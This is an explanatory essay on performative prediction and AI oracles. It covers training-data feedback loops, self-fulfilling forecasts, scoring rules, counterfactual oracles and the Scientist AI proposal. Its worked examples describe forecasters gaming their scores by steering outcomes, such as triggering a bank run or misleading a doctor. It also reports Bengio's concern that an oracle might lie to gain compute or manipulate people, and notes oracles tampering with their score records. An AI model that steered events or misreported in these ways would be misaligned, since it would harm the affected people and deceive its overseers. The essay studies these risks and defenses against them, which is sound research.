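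Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for developers to close the larger loop. The loosest is for model-written web pages to enter the next generation's training data. A tighter one is to fine-tune future versions of a chatbot on its conversations with users. The tightest is continuous online learning, in which the model's outputs and the users' responses update it directly. In a tighter loop, the effects return sooner, successive versions share more of their parameters, and interactions make up a larger part of the training data. They expected companies to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and act on their own.

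### A pull without a goal

Training could produce this effect even if the model has no goals. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, gives the example of a model that produces an especially good explanation of a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model has, or discovers, the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces that computation because the explanation is now common in the text. Over many rounds, training favors computations whose earlier outputs made the world's text more like those outputs. The essay marks this part of the argument as speculative.

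This is compatible with the gradient argument because the effect builds up across training runs, not within one. But the example also shows that training contributes little to the effect. The explanation spread because people found it useful, and the next model would learn it just as well if a schoolteacher had invented it. The process favors text that gets copied, which doesn't necessarily make a model's predictions easier.

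Outputs that return as training data shift the data only if they differ from the text that the model learned from. Suppose that people use a certain explanation in 30 percent of texts on a topic. A model that reproduces this pattern faithfully also uses the explanation 30 percent of the time, so mixing any amount of its output into the next training set leaves the share at 30 percent. The published outputs might differ from the original text because people publish only the answers they like, or because the developer trains the chatbot to favor a certain style.

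Kulveit accepts that a model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent of fixed priors, though it might implicitly move the world a little toward what it has learned. He suggests that the developer's later training fixes some of the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would write, and that the assistant's outputs could then pull other text toward those beliefs. He compares this to the worry that chatbots will spread their creators' politics. Filan doubts that these beliefs are very deep, since anyone can undo the safety training of a very large model for less than $100. Kulveit agrees that the human case is different, because a person's fixed priors are present the whole time she is learning about the world.

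If most people use the chatbot as the developer released it, a shallow habit is enough to support the weaker claim that text will drift. Kulveit and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that closing the loop would lead models to become more like agents and learn to change the world to match their predictions. The explanation example doesn't support the stronger claim, because the model does nothing in order to spread its explanation and could not distinguish a spreading explanation from one that was already popular.

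### How strong the pull could be

The web now contains a lot of model-written text that could return as data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and corrected for errors made by their AI-text detector. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

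These figures describe the web, not any developer's training set. They also include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so the fraction of words that come from models may be lower. But they leave out text by people who learned a phrase or an idea from a chatbot and then wrote it themselves, which is how the explanation spreads in Kulveit's example.

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Let a be the fraction of training text that models wrote. Suppose that people keep using the explanation 30 percent of the time, and that later training makes each chatbot use it 20 percentage points more often than its training text did. If x is the explanation's share in one generation's training text, its share in the next generation's is

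(1 − a) × 30 + a × (x + 20)

If *a* is 24 percent, the share rises from 30 to 34.8 percent in one generation and levels off at about 36.3 percent. Most of the change comes in the first generation because each later increase is only 24 percent as large as the one before. If the developers removed the habit, its effect on the training text would shrink by the same factor each generation.

| Assumption | Long-run share of the explanation |
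|---|---|
| Models wrote 24% of the text and all have the habit | 36.3% |
| Models wrote 11.6% and all have the habit | 32.6% |
| Models wrote 24%, but only one of four equally prolific developers' models has the habit | 31.6% |
| Models wrote 24%, and a filter removes four-fifths of it | 31.3% |
| Models wrote 60% and all have the habit | 60% |

The 11.6 percent is Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the most central websites, those that other sites, especially well-connected ones, link to most. Their estimate for the least central sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, was 27.5 percent. A developer who favored well-linked sites would therefore take in less model-written text even without trying to detect it. News articles may also contain less. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, about 9 percent of which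 showed signs of AI use.

Filtering by detection is harder. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars, one of the detectors they tested, only on English pages because it caught just 15 percent of the AI-written text in a benchmark of other languages. A filter built on it would let most non-English AI text through. Detectors also can't remove ideas that people have picked up from chatbots and put in their own words, because the wording shows no trace of the source.

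When many companies' models write for the same web, each model's habits enter competitors' training data as well as its own company's. Kulveit notes that many language models from other companies have taken themselves for ChatGPT, presumably because so much of the text about chatbots is about ChatGPT. Text from and about one model can clearly influence others, but this mixing weakens the idea that a model pulls the world toward itself. Habits that differ between companies partly cancel out, but if the companies all train their chatbots to write in a similar way, the habits add up and the web drifts toward a style that no single model is responsible for.

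Long gaps between model generations also weaken the pull, because people write new text in the meantime and the next model may have a different design and learn different computations. The mathematical explanation could still carry over, since any capable model can learn it from the text, but a quirk that depends on one model's parameters could carry over only if it left a recognizable trace in the writing.

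Training on conversations would remove some of these limits. The developer collects the data directly from its own chatbot, so competitors' outputs don't dilute them, and it can start the next version from the current one's parameters. The fraction a could be far higher than on the open web. In the calculation, the long-run shift grows faster than a does, from about 6 points when a is 24 percent to 30 points when a is 60 percent. The result also depends on whether the developer trains the model to predict the chatbot's replies or the users' messages. Training on the replies feeds the chatbot's habits back directly. The users' messages include people's reactions to what the chatbot wrote, so if the chatbot had led them to ask short, predictable questions, the next version would have easier text to predict.

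## The view that a published forecast already changes what it predicts

A model's influence on web text affects the model only at its next round of training. A forecast that people read can change the event it predicts much sooner, without any retraining. Economists were already arguing in the 1920s about whether this makes public forecasting impossible.

Morgenstern argued against economic forecasting in 1928. He thought people's reactions would make any widely accepted forecast fail, and that a forecaster could not avoid this by allowing for the reactions in advance. He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is taking a train to Dover to get away from Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects him to go all the way, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning can continue forever. A forecaster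 who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction seems to face the same regress, because the public will react to the corrected forecast too.

### A forecast that is still right after people read it

A generation later, economists proved that the regress can end. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered a commodity whose price depends on the price its suppliers expect. In the same year, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect). All three asked whether some forecast equals the outcome it causes.

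Let P be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1 such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(P) be the outcome that follows, which also lies between 0 and 1. The proof looks at the gap between them:

g(P) = R(P) − P

At P = 0 the gap is R(0), which cannot be negative. At P = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the gap is continuous too and must equal zero at some P from 0 to 1. At that point R(P) = P, so the forecast comes true after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give Simon's version as a drawing exercise, in which any line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once.

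The proof works whether people follow the forecast or defy it, and however strongly they react, but their reaction must vary continuously with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. The distancing prevents the wave, so no wave follows a forecast above one half. A wave does follow any forecast of one half or less, so no forecast is right. If the officials reacted gradually, with a chance of acting equal to the forecast, a forecast of 0.5 would be right.

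Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share cannot respond continuously to a forecast. This only slightly weakens Simon's argument, because if a tiny change in the forecast never changes more than one vote, some forecast will be within one vote of the result.

A more serious limitation is that the proof doesn't show the forecaster how to find the right number. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the fundraising example, the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5p when the published forecast is p, so the right forecast is 0.6. If donors gave the forecast only half as much weight, the chance would be 0.3 + 0.25p and the right forecast would be 0.4. A forecaster who overestimated her credibility and published 0.6 would then be wrong, because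 the chance would be only 0.45. According to Jordan (1980), *On the predictability of economic events*, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When credibility replaces knowledge

Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group with many hermits, a forecaster can make a correct public forecast only if she could also have made a correct private one. In a group of trackers who fully believe her, her public forecast can come true even if she knows nothing about what would have happened without it.

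Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes an economist with worthless theories who concludes that Smith's bank will soon collapse and publishes the finding. Worried customers withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. If publication was enough to guarantee the collapse, the collapse is no evidence for the theories, because it would have happened whether they were true or false.

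Publishing a forecast usually only shifts the probabilities of outcomes, which can make a correct prediction stronger or weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Kopec imagines an election in which three voters each flip a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that the first voter will choose X, and so predicts that X will win. If the prediction stays secret, X is three times as likely to win if the theory is true as if it is false (3/4 against 1/4). If the announcement persuades the second voter to choose X, X is only twice as likely to win (1 against 1/2), so the win is weaker evidence for the theory. Other reactions can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 the correct prediction is evidence against the theory.

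### Best on its own data, or best overall

Perdomo and colleagues extended the question to machine learning, where a model makes forecasts about many people and usually cannot be right about all of them. They look for a model with low loss rather than a forecast that comes true, and low loss can mean two different things.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about. Writing θₛ for the stable model:

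Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every model θ

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ

For a single probability scored by squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. In the fundraising example, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal forecast is 1. An optimal model never has a higher loss than a stable one, and the difference between them comes from steering.

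Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A company can collect data while its model is in use, train a new model on them, and see whether the two models match. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a better one exists. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that a model is optimal without knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce.

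### What repeated retraining finds

When data shift, companies usually retrain. They deploy a model, collect the new data, fit another model to them and deploy that one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, where distance is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves.
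- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit.

Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people's reaction to a change in the model is weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

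For squared error on a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This means that raising the forecast by ten percentage points must change the true probability by less than ten. In the fundraising example, ε is 0.5. Each year the charity publishes the success rate that its previous forecast produced, which halves the forecast's distance from 0.6. The table shows what happens if the charity starts with a forecast of 0.2 or with the optimal forecast of 1.

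| Round | Forecast, starting at 0.2 | Expected squared error | Forecast, starting at 1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.245 | 0.65 | 0.235 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Retraining fits the latest results as if they would stay the same under the next forecast, so it can move a forecast away from the steering optimum as easily as it can improve a bad guess. A charity that starts at 0.2 lowers its error every year, but one that starts at 1 follows the same procedure and raises its error every year, so the procedure is not a search for the lowest possible error.

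If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose again that officials' chance of preventing a Covid wave equals the forecast p, so that the chance of a wave is 1 − p. Here ε is 1. The forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will go to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and keep alternating. If she moved only halfway toward the latest result, she would get from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step. Perdomo and colleagues also found cases where retraining cycles forever no matter how weakly people react, because the loss is linear in the parameters, which makes γ zero.

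They also proved that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. In the fundraising example, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. If donors reacted a tenth as strongly, the bound would be 0.05. So when a forecaster has little influence, it hardly matters whether training finds the stable model or the optimal one.

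### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

The fundraising example has only one self-consistent forecast. When people react more strongly there can be several, and a forecaster can then be perfectly honest and still decide what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With slightly different numbers from theirs, let the probability of a run after a forecast of p be

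R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.10)(p − 0.50)(p − 0.98)

The product is zero when p is 0.10, 0.50 or 0.98, so R(p) = p at those values. If the newspaper publishes a 10 percent chance of a run, most readers leave their money in the bank, but if it publishes 98 percent, they rush to withdraw. In both cases, the actual chance of a run equals the published one.

Since none of these forecasts misses the true probability, their expected squared error consists only of the remaining chance, p(1 − p).

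| Self-consistent forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 |

A forecaster who understood how readers react and wanted the lowest expected error would choose 0.98 over 0.10 and cause the run. She would not have to state anything false. If she were also willing to exaggerate, she could forecast 1, which would make the probability of a run 0.9865 and lower the expected error to 0.0135.

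Other proper scoring rules, which reward honesty only when the forecast has no effect on the event, do not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under any such rule, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is either the lowest or the highest, depending on the rule. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models both treat the two outcomes alike, so both give the better score to the forecast closer to certainty, here the forecast of a run.

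Retraining can also end in a run, but for a different reason. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the frequency of runs at similar banks under the previous one. If it starts at 0.60, it will go to about 0.63, 0.66 and 0.71, and eventually to 0.98. If it starts at 0.40, it will go to about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.31, and eventually to 0.10. The forecasts move away from 0.50 because the response has a slope greater than 1 there, so small deviations grow. The result of retraining therefore depends on the starting forecast, whereas minimizing expected error leads to the run from any starting point. Neither procedure takes into account whether depositors keep their savings.

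### Paying for honesty

If influence distorts the incentives of a forecaster who wants a good score, a better scoring rule might correct them. Oesterheld and colleagues work out how large the distortion is. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p that is exactly right. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

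The left side is the gap between the forecast and the true probability. On the right, R′(p) is the strength of the forecaster's influence, and G′ and G″ are the slope and curvature of G. With squared error the fraction equals p − ½, so the forecaster exaggerates more when she has more influence and when her forecast is further from ½. The gap is zero only if her influence is zero at that forecast or G is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response is drawn at random, under mild conditions, the probability of either is zero.

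One paper estimated how large the errors might be by generating 1,000 random linear rules for how the probabilities of five possible outcomes respond to a forecast. It found the forecast that scored best under a squared-error rule in the 948 cases its program could solve in time. Inaccuracy was measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The average was 0.10, half of the forecasts were off by more than 0.076, and a quarter were off by more than 0.138. The paper concludes that errors above 5 to 10 percent are common in this setting. Because the strength of the forecast's influence was also drawn at random, the results show that the distortion can be substantial, but not how large it is for any real forecaster.

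For events with two outcomes, the formula shows how to shrink the miss. If G is the exponential function e^(kp), then G′/G″ is 1/k, so a large enough k makes the miss as small as anyone wants. In the fundraising example with k = 50, the best forecast is no longer 1 but 0.62, and the true chance is then 0.61. But under this rule, the same small misstatement costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI model trained this way might learn to predict accurately near 2/3 but not near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

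This fix does not work when there are three or more possible outcomes, as in an election with three candidates. Whatever proper scoring rule the designer picks, outcomes could respond to the forecast, with limited strength, in a way that makes every best-scoring forecast inaccurate. When the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### Audits

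An alternative is to punish forecasters caught misstating probabilities. In the main model of Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, a forecast drags the true probability part of the way toward itself. The fundraising drive fits this model if its undisturbed chance is 0.6 and the forecast drags it halfway. Suppose that an audit catches the forecaster with probability (p − 0.6)² and costs her K. With squared error as the score, her best forecast is then

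p = 0.6 + 0.05/K

A penalty of 1 lowers her forecast from 1 to 0.65, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.605. No finite penalty lowers it to 0.6. Near the honest forecast, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, while the gain from influencing the event stays the same, so she always gains by exaggerating a little. Chan proves that this happens under every strictly proper rule unless the undisturbed probability is 0, ½ or 1. In a second model, confident forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks certain. The forecaster then understates her confidence.

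Chan proposes to stop rewarding accuracy. If the forecaster gets a flat fee and faces only the audit, she gains nothing by influencing the outcome and does best by reporting 0.6. But this works only if the auditor can tell how far a forecast was from the truth, which is close to knowing the answer. Chan also notes that an algorithm has no salary to lose, and leaves open how an audit could penalize one.

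Dividing the forecast among many people also reduces the incentive to shift the event. Oesterheld and colleagues modeled a prediction market, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, none can gain much by shifting the event, and the market's forecast is close to a self-consistent one. This removes the exaggeration, but there can still be several correct forecasts. In the bank example, the market could settle at 10 percent or at 98 percent.

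### Forecasts for each thing people might do

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the circularity by predicting what would happen under different policies instead of simply what will happen. For example, they can predict a Covid wave if officials do nothing and no wave if officials impose distancing. Both predictions stay correct whatever officials decide after reading them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

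Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition. If the public also reads the Covid forecast and stays home without waiting for the officials, forecasting separately for each official decision is not enough. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming that the forecast has no such direct effect. When that assumption holds and every possible decision keeps occurring some of the time, one round of training on enough data can find the correct forecasts, and retraining leaves them unchanged.

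Scoring remains a problem because people observe an outcome only for the decision they take. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that can be read as a doctor choosing between two treatments. The old treatment cures half of patients and the new one cures a quarter. The doctor asks a forecaster for both probabilities and uses the treatment with the higher number. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor uses the old treatment, and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she gives the old treatment a 20 percent chance and the new one its true 25 percent, the doctor uses the new one, and her expected error falls to about 0.19. The patients do worse, and nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such misreporting in general, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition.

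Making forecasters compete may reduce their incentive to influence the decision. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) scores several forecasters jointly so that one's gain is another's loss. A case that is easier to predict improves everyone's accuracy, so no forecaster gains an advantage over a rival by pushing the doctor toward it. Hudson proves that this scoring removes the incentive. In a toy environment, training on the competitive score also made predictions more accurate and could eliminate manipulation that the forecasters had learned earlier.

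Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One pays the forecaster mainly for the result the decision maker wants, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. If she earns 1 when the patient recovers and at most 0.2 for accuracy, steering the doctor to the worse treatment costs her 0.25 in expected pay for recovery, which the bonus is too small to make up. To set a small enough bonus, the doctor has to know in advance roughly how much the treatments differ. The scheme also gives the forecaster a direct interest in what happens to the patient, which is useful if the payment matches what people want but risky otherwise.

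The other solution takes the event's own randomness out of the score. If n cases follow the same forecast f for the same decision, and a fraction m of them turn out positive, the penalty is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average this penalty equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. In the fundraising example, the average penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 1 and zero for a forecast of 0.6, so the forecast of 0.6 scores better, whereas squared error favors the forecast of 1. In the bank example, all three self-consistent forecasts have an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer a run or to avoid one. But the calculation needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a single bank facing a possible run provides only one.

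## The view that training can be designed to remove the incentive

A repaired scoring rule is meant to give honest forecasts the best score even when the forecast affects the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, instead kept an ordinary scoring rule and applied it only to forecasts that nobody reads. They were writing about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, and they assumed that at least one possible answer would trick people into giving the oracle more freedom.

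### Scoring only what nobody reads

Their counterfactual oracle writes each answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterward. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event. A separate program then waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. The reward is

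R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it can't increase its reward by influencing people. It does best by reporting what it expects F to be when nobody reads the answer. Suppose that the bank from the previous section has a 20 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing a forecast of 98 percent would still cause a run, but the oracle would earn nothing for it. If the forecast isn't printed, 98 percent has an expected squared error of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 20 percent.

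*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram, the world in which people read the answer has no influence on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change that world.

### Answers about an unread world

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, while its readers may want to know what will happen once they have seen it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 without publicity, the correct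 hidden forecast is 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

When people want a warning, they often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that making the predictions will stop them from coming true. If officials hear that a Covid wave is 90 percent likely if nobody is warned, they can impose distancing, and the absence of a wave would not make the forecast wrong. This kind of forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast appears.

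Learning is also slow, because the system scores only the answers it hides. If it hides 1 percent of them, it needs 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. Users lose the hidden answers, and somebody still has to find out the truth in those cases. For example, doctors would have to test a medical treatment without seeing the oracle's answer about whether it works. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design also assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring program, so it doesn't protect against record tampering.

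*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but their quality depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the possible answers, for instance to yes or no. This limits the effect an answer can have, but people read every answer, so a self-fulfilling one can still earn a reward.

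### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain and forecast events without pursuing goals. The paper acknowledges that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, said an oracle that wanted to make good predictions forever could lie now to get more computing power, or simplify the world by getting people to kill each other. He attributes this danger to reinforcement learning, which earlier researchers had thought was the only way to train an oracle.

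The 2025 proposal would train the system on a static dataset and give it no memory from one question to the next. When a forecast might influence events, users could ask for the probability assuming that someone deletes the answer immediately. This is the question Armstrong and O'Rourke use, except that no answers are actually erased. Bengio and colleagues also noted that if the assumption contradicts what the system knows, the assumption has probability zero and any answer is formally acceptable. A system with a hidden agenda could then choose the answer that served it.

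Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a formal argument about one component, the Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns a probability that y is true. The target of training is the answer that Bayes's rule would give:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is a fixed set of n records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any records. The prior should favor short causal explanations. The records separate what people said from what is true, so "the company said its product is safe" does not count as proof that the product is safe. The Predictor has to explain why people say things rather than imitate them, and Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep it from learning human goals along with human language.

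### Training without consequences

The central requirement of this view is consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. This applies to the loss, the rule for updating the parameters and the choice of checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that developers keep). Developers must choose the checkpoint by its fit to fixed data, not by its error after release.

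Ordinary pretraining on old text already meets much of this requirement. The new design also rules out the reinforcement learning that usually follows pretraining, as well as picking whichever checkpoint does best in use. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers.

A second, formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. If any relabeling of possible futures leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabeled copy alike. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published chance of an upward step becomes the true chance, as long as it is between 1/4 and 3/4, so a predictor could push the number toward 10 with forecasts that are all exactly right. Swapping up and down gives an equally likely future. A consequence-invariant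 predictor that forecasts 0.7 when the number is at 3 must therefore forecast 0.3 when it is at −3, so it can't push the number toward 10 from every position.

It can still push the number toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which matters for steering because a number that stays near 0 is easier to predict than one that wanders. The mirror symmetry alone also would not rule out rewarding accuracy after release. A forecast of 3/4 or 1/4 makes the next step easier to predict than a forecast of 1/2, with an expected squared error of 0.19 instead of 0.25. A training process that ended at 3/4 as often as at 1/4 would be symmetric and still favor steering.

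The plain-language version of the requirement forbids such a reward. Bengio and colleagues argue only that the formal version excludes rewarding a predictor for bringing about one outcome rather than another that was equally likely. They leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work.

### Publishing an answer as an action

The 2026 design also changes what the Predictor forecasts when its answer could affect the event. It treats the published answer as an intervention, an action from outside that can change the future but gives no new evidence about the past. Users can ask how likely y would be if the system published the number q. A forecast is then consistent if

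q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the Predictor's probability, and "do" marks the intervention. This is the fixed-point condition from the previous section, except that the Predictor estimates how people would respond.

For the bank, the Predictor could find that forecasts of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.98 would each be accurate if published. The scaffold, rather than the Predictor, chooses among them. It is ordinary program code around the Predictor and must use explicit criteria that people can audit. One allowed criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the operators have listed a bank run as a harm, the scaffold publishes 0.10. If they haven't, the other criteria may not prevent it from publishing 0.98.

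Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published, as with the officials who prevent a Covid wave whenever its forecast probability is above one half. The scaffold can then look for the forecast with the smallest error, but in this example that error is one half, so it would be better to withhold the answer. As a guardrail, the scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate, before releasing an answer, how much publication would raise the probability of a listed harm, and it blocks the answer if the increase is too large.

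These forecasts are more useful to a reader than a counterfactual oracle's, because they describe the world in which people have read them. But they require a choice that a counterfactual oracle's forecasts do not. Making that choice in readable code is better than leaving it to a trained network, but somebody still has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

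### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Even with the right target, training might produce something else along the way. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability of a dangerous result:

ν(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The terms have these meanings:

- ν(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at a given step. The operators first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all.
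- R_shell describes how common dangerous predictors are before training. Sort all randomly initialized networks into narrow bands by their loss, and find the dangerous share of each band. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands proves the bound. For example, if no band had more than one dangerous network in a billion, and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

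| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given that C_bad is finite |
| The exact target, Pₙ, is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| Pₙ itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and operators must check it for each harm |

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each, while the Predictor approves every reply. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single defect could cause all the errors. If the predictors that underrate one psychological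 risk underrate all of them, the share is one in 100. Bengio and colleagues concede in their appendix that harmful predictors can be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with the most common ways in which predictors of similar loss differ.

R_shell is the worst share in any loss band, including the low-loss bands, which contain only the extremely rare random networks that happen to predict about as well as a trained one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A typical one can do almost nothing, but that is no reason to expect these rare networks to be safe.

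Consequence-invariance supports the other factor. Because training doesn't reward causing the harm, it can raise the dangerous share only through a chance link between danger and something it does reward, such as coherence. Nobody can yet calculate how strong those links are. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many models and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, although a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

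The bound also gives little protection when a single correct forecast can cause the harm. A forecast of 0.98 for the bank involves no error, so any protection has to come from the scaffold and its list of harms. The guarantees also apply only to predictors that developers train from scratch. Bengio said in the interview that they would not hold if developers adapted an existing language model, though he thinks doing so might still make the model more honest.

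### Goals that training did not reward

A predictor could also acquire a goal by accident and forecast well only because doing so serves that goal. Ordinary pretraining doesn't rule this out. The 2026 design partly addresses it by also requiring the Predictor to learn cases in which a forecast changes the outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small examples of this and adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor's loss is zero only if it matches Pₙ on every question in a fixed family, including questions about the effects of its own answers. A predictor that distorted its answers to influence readers would no longer match Pₙ.

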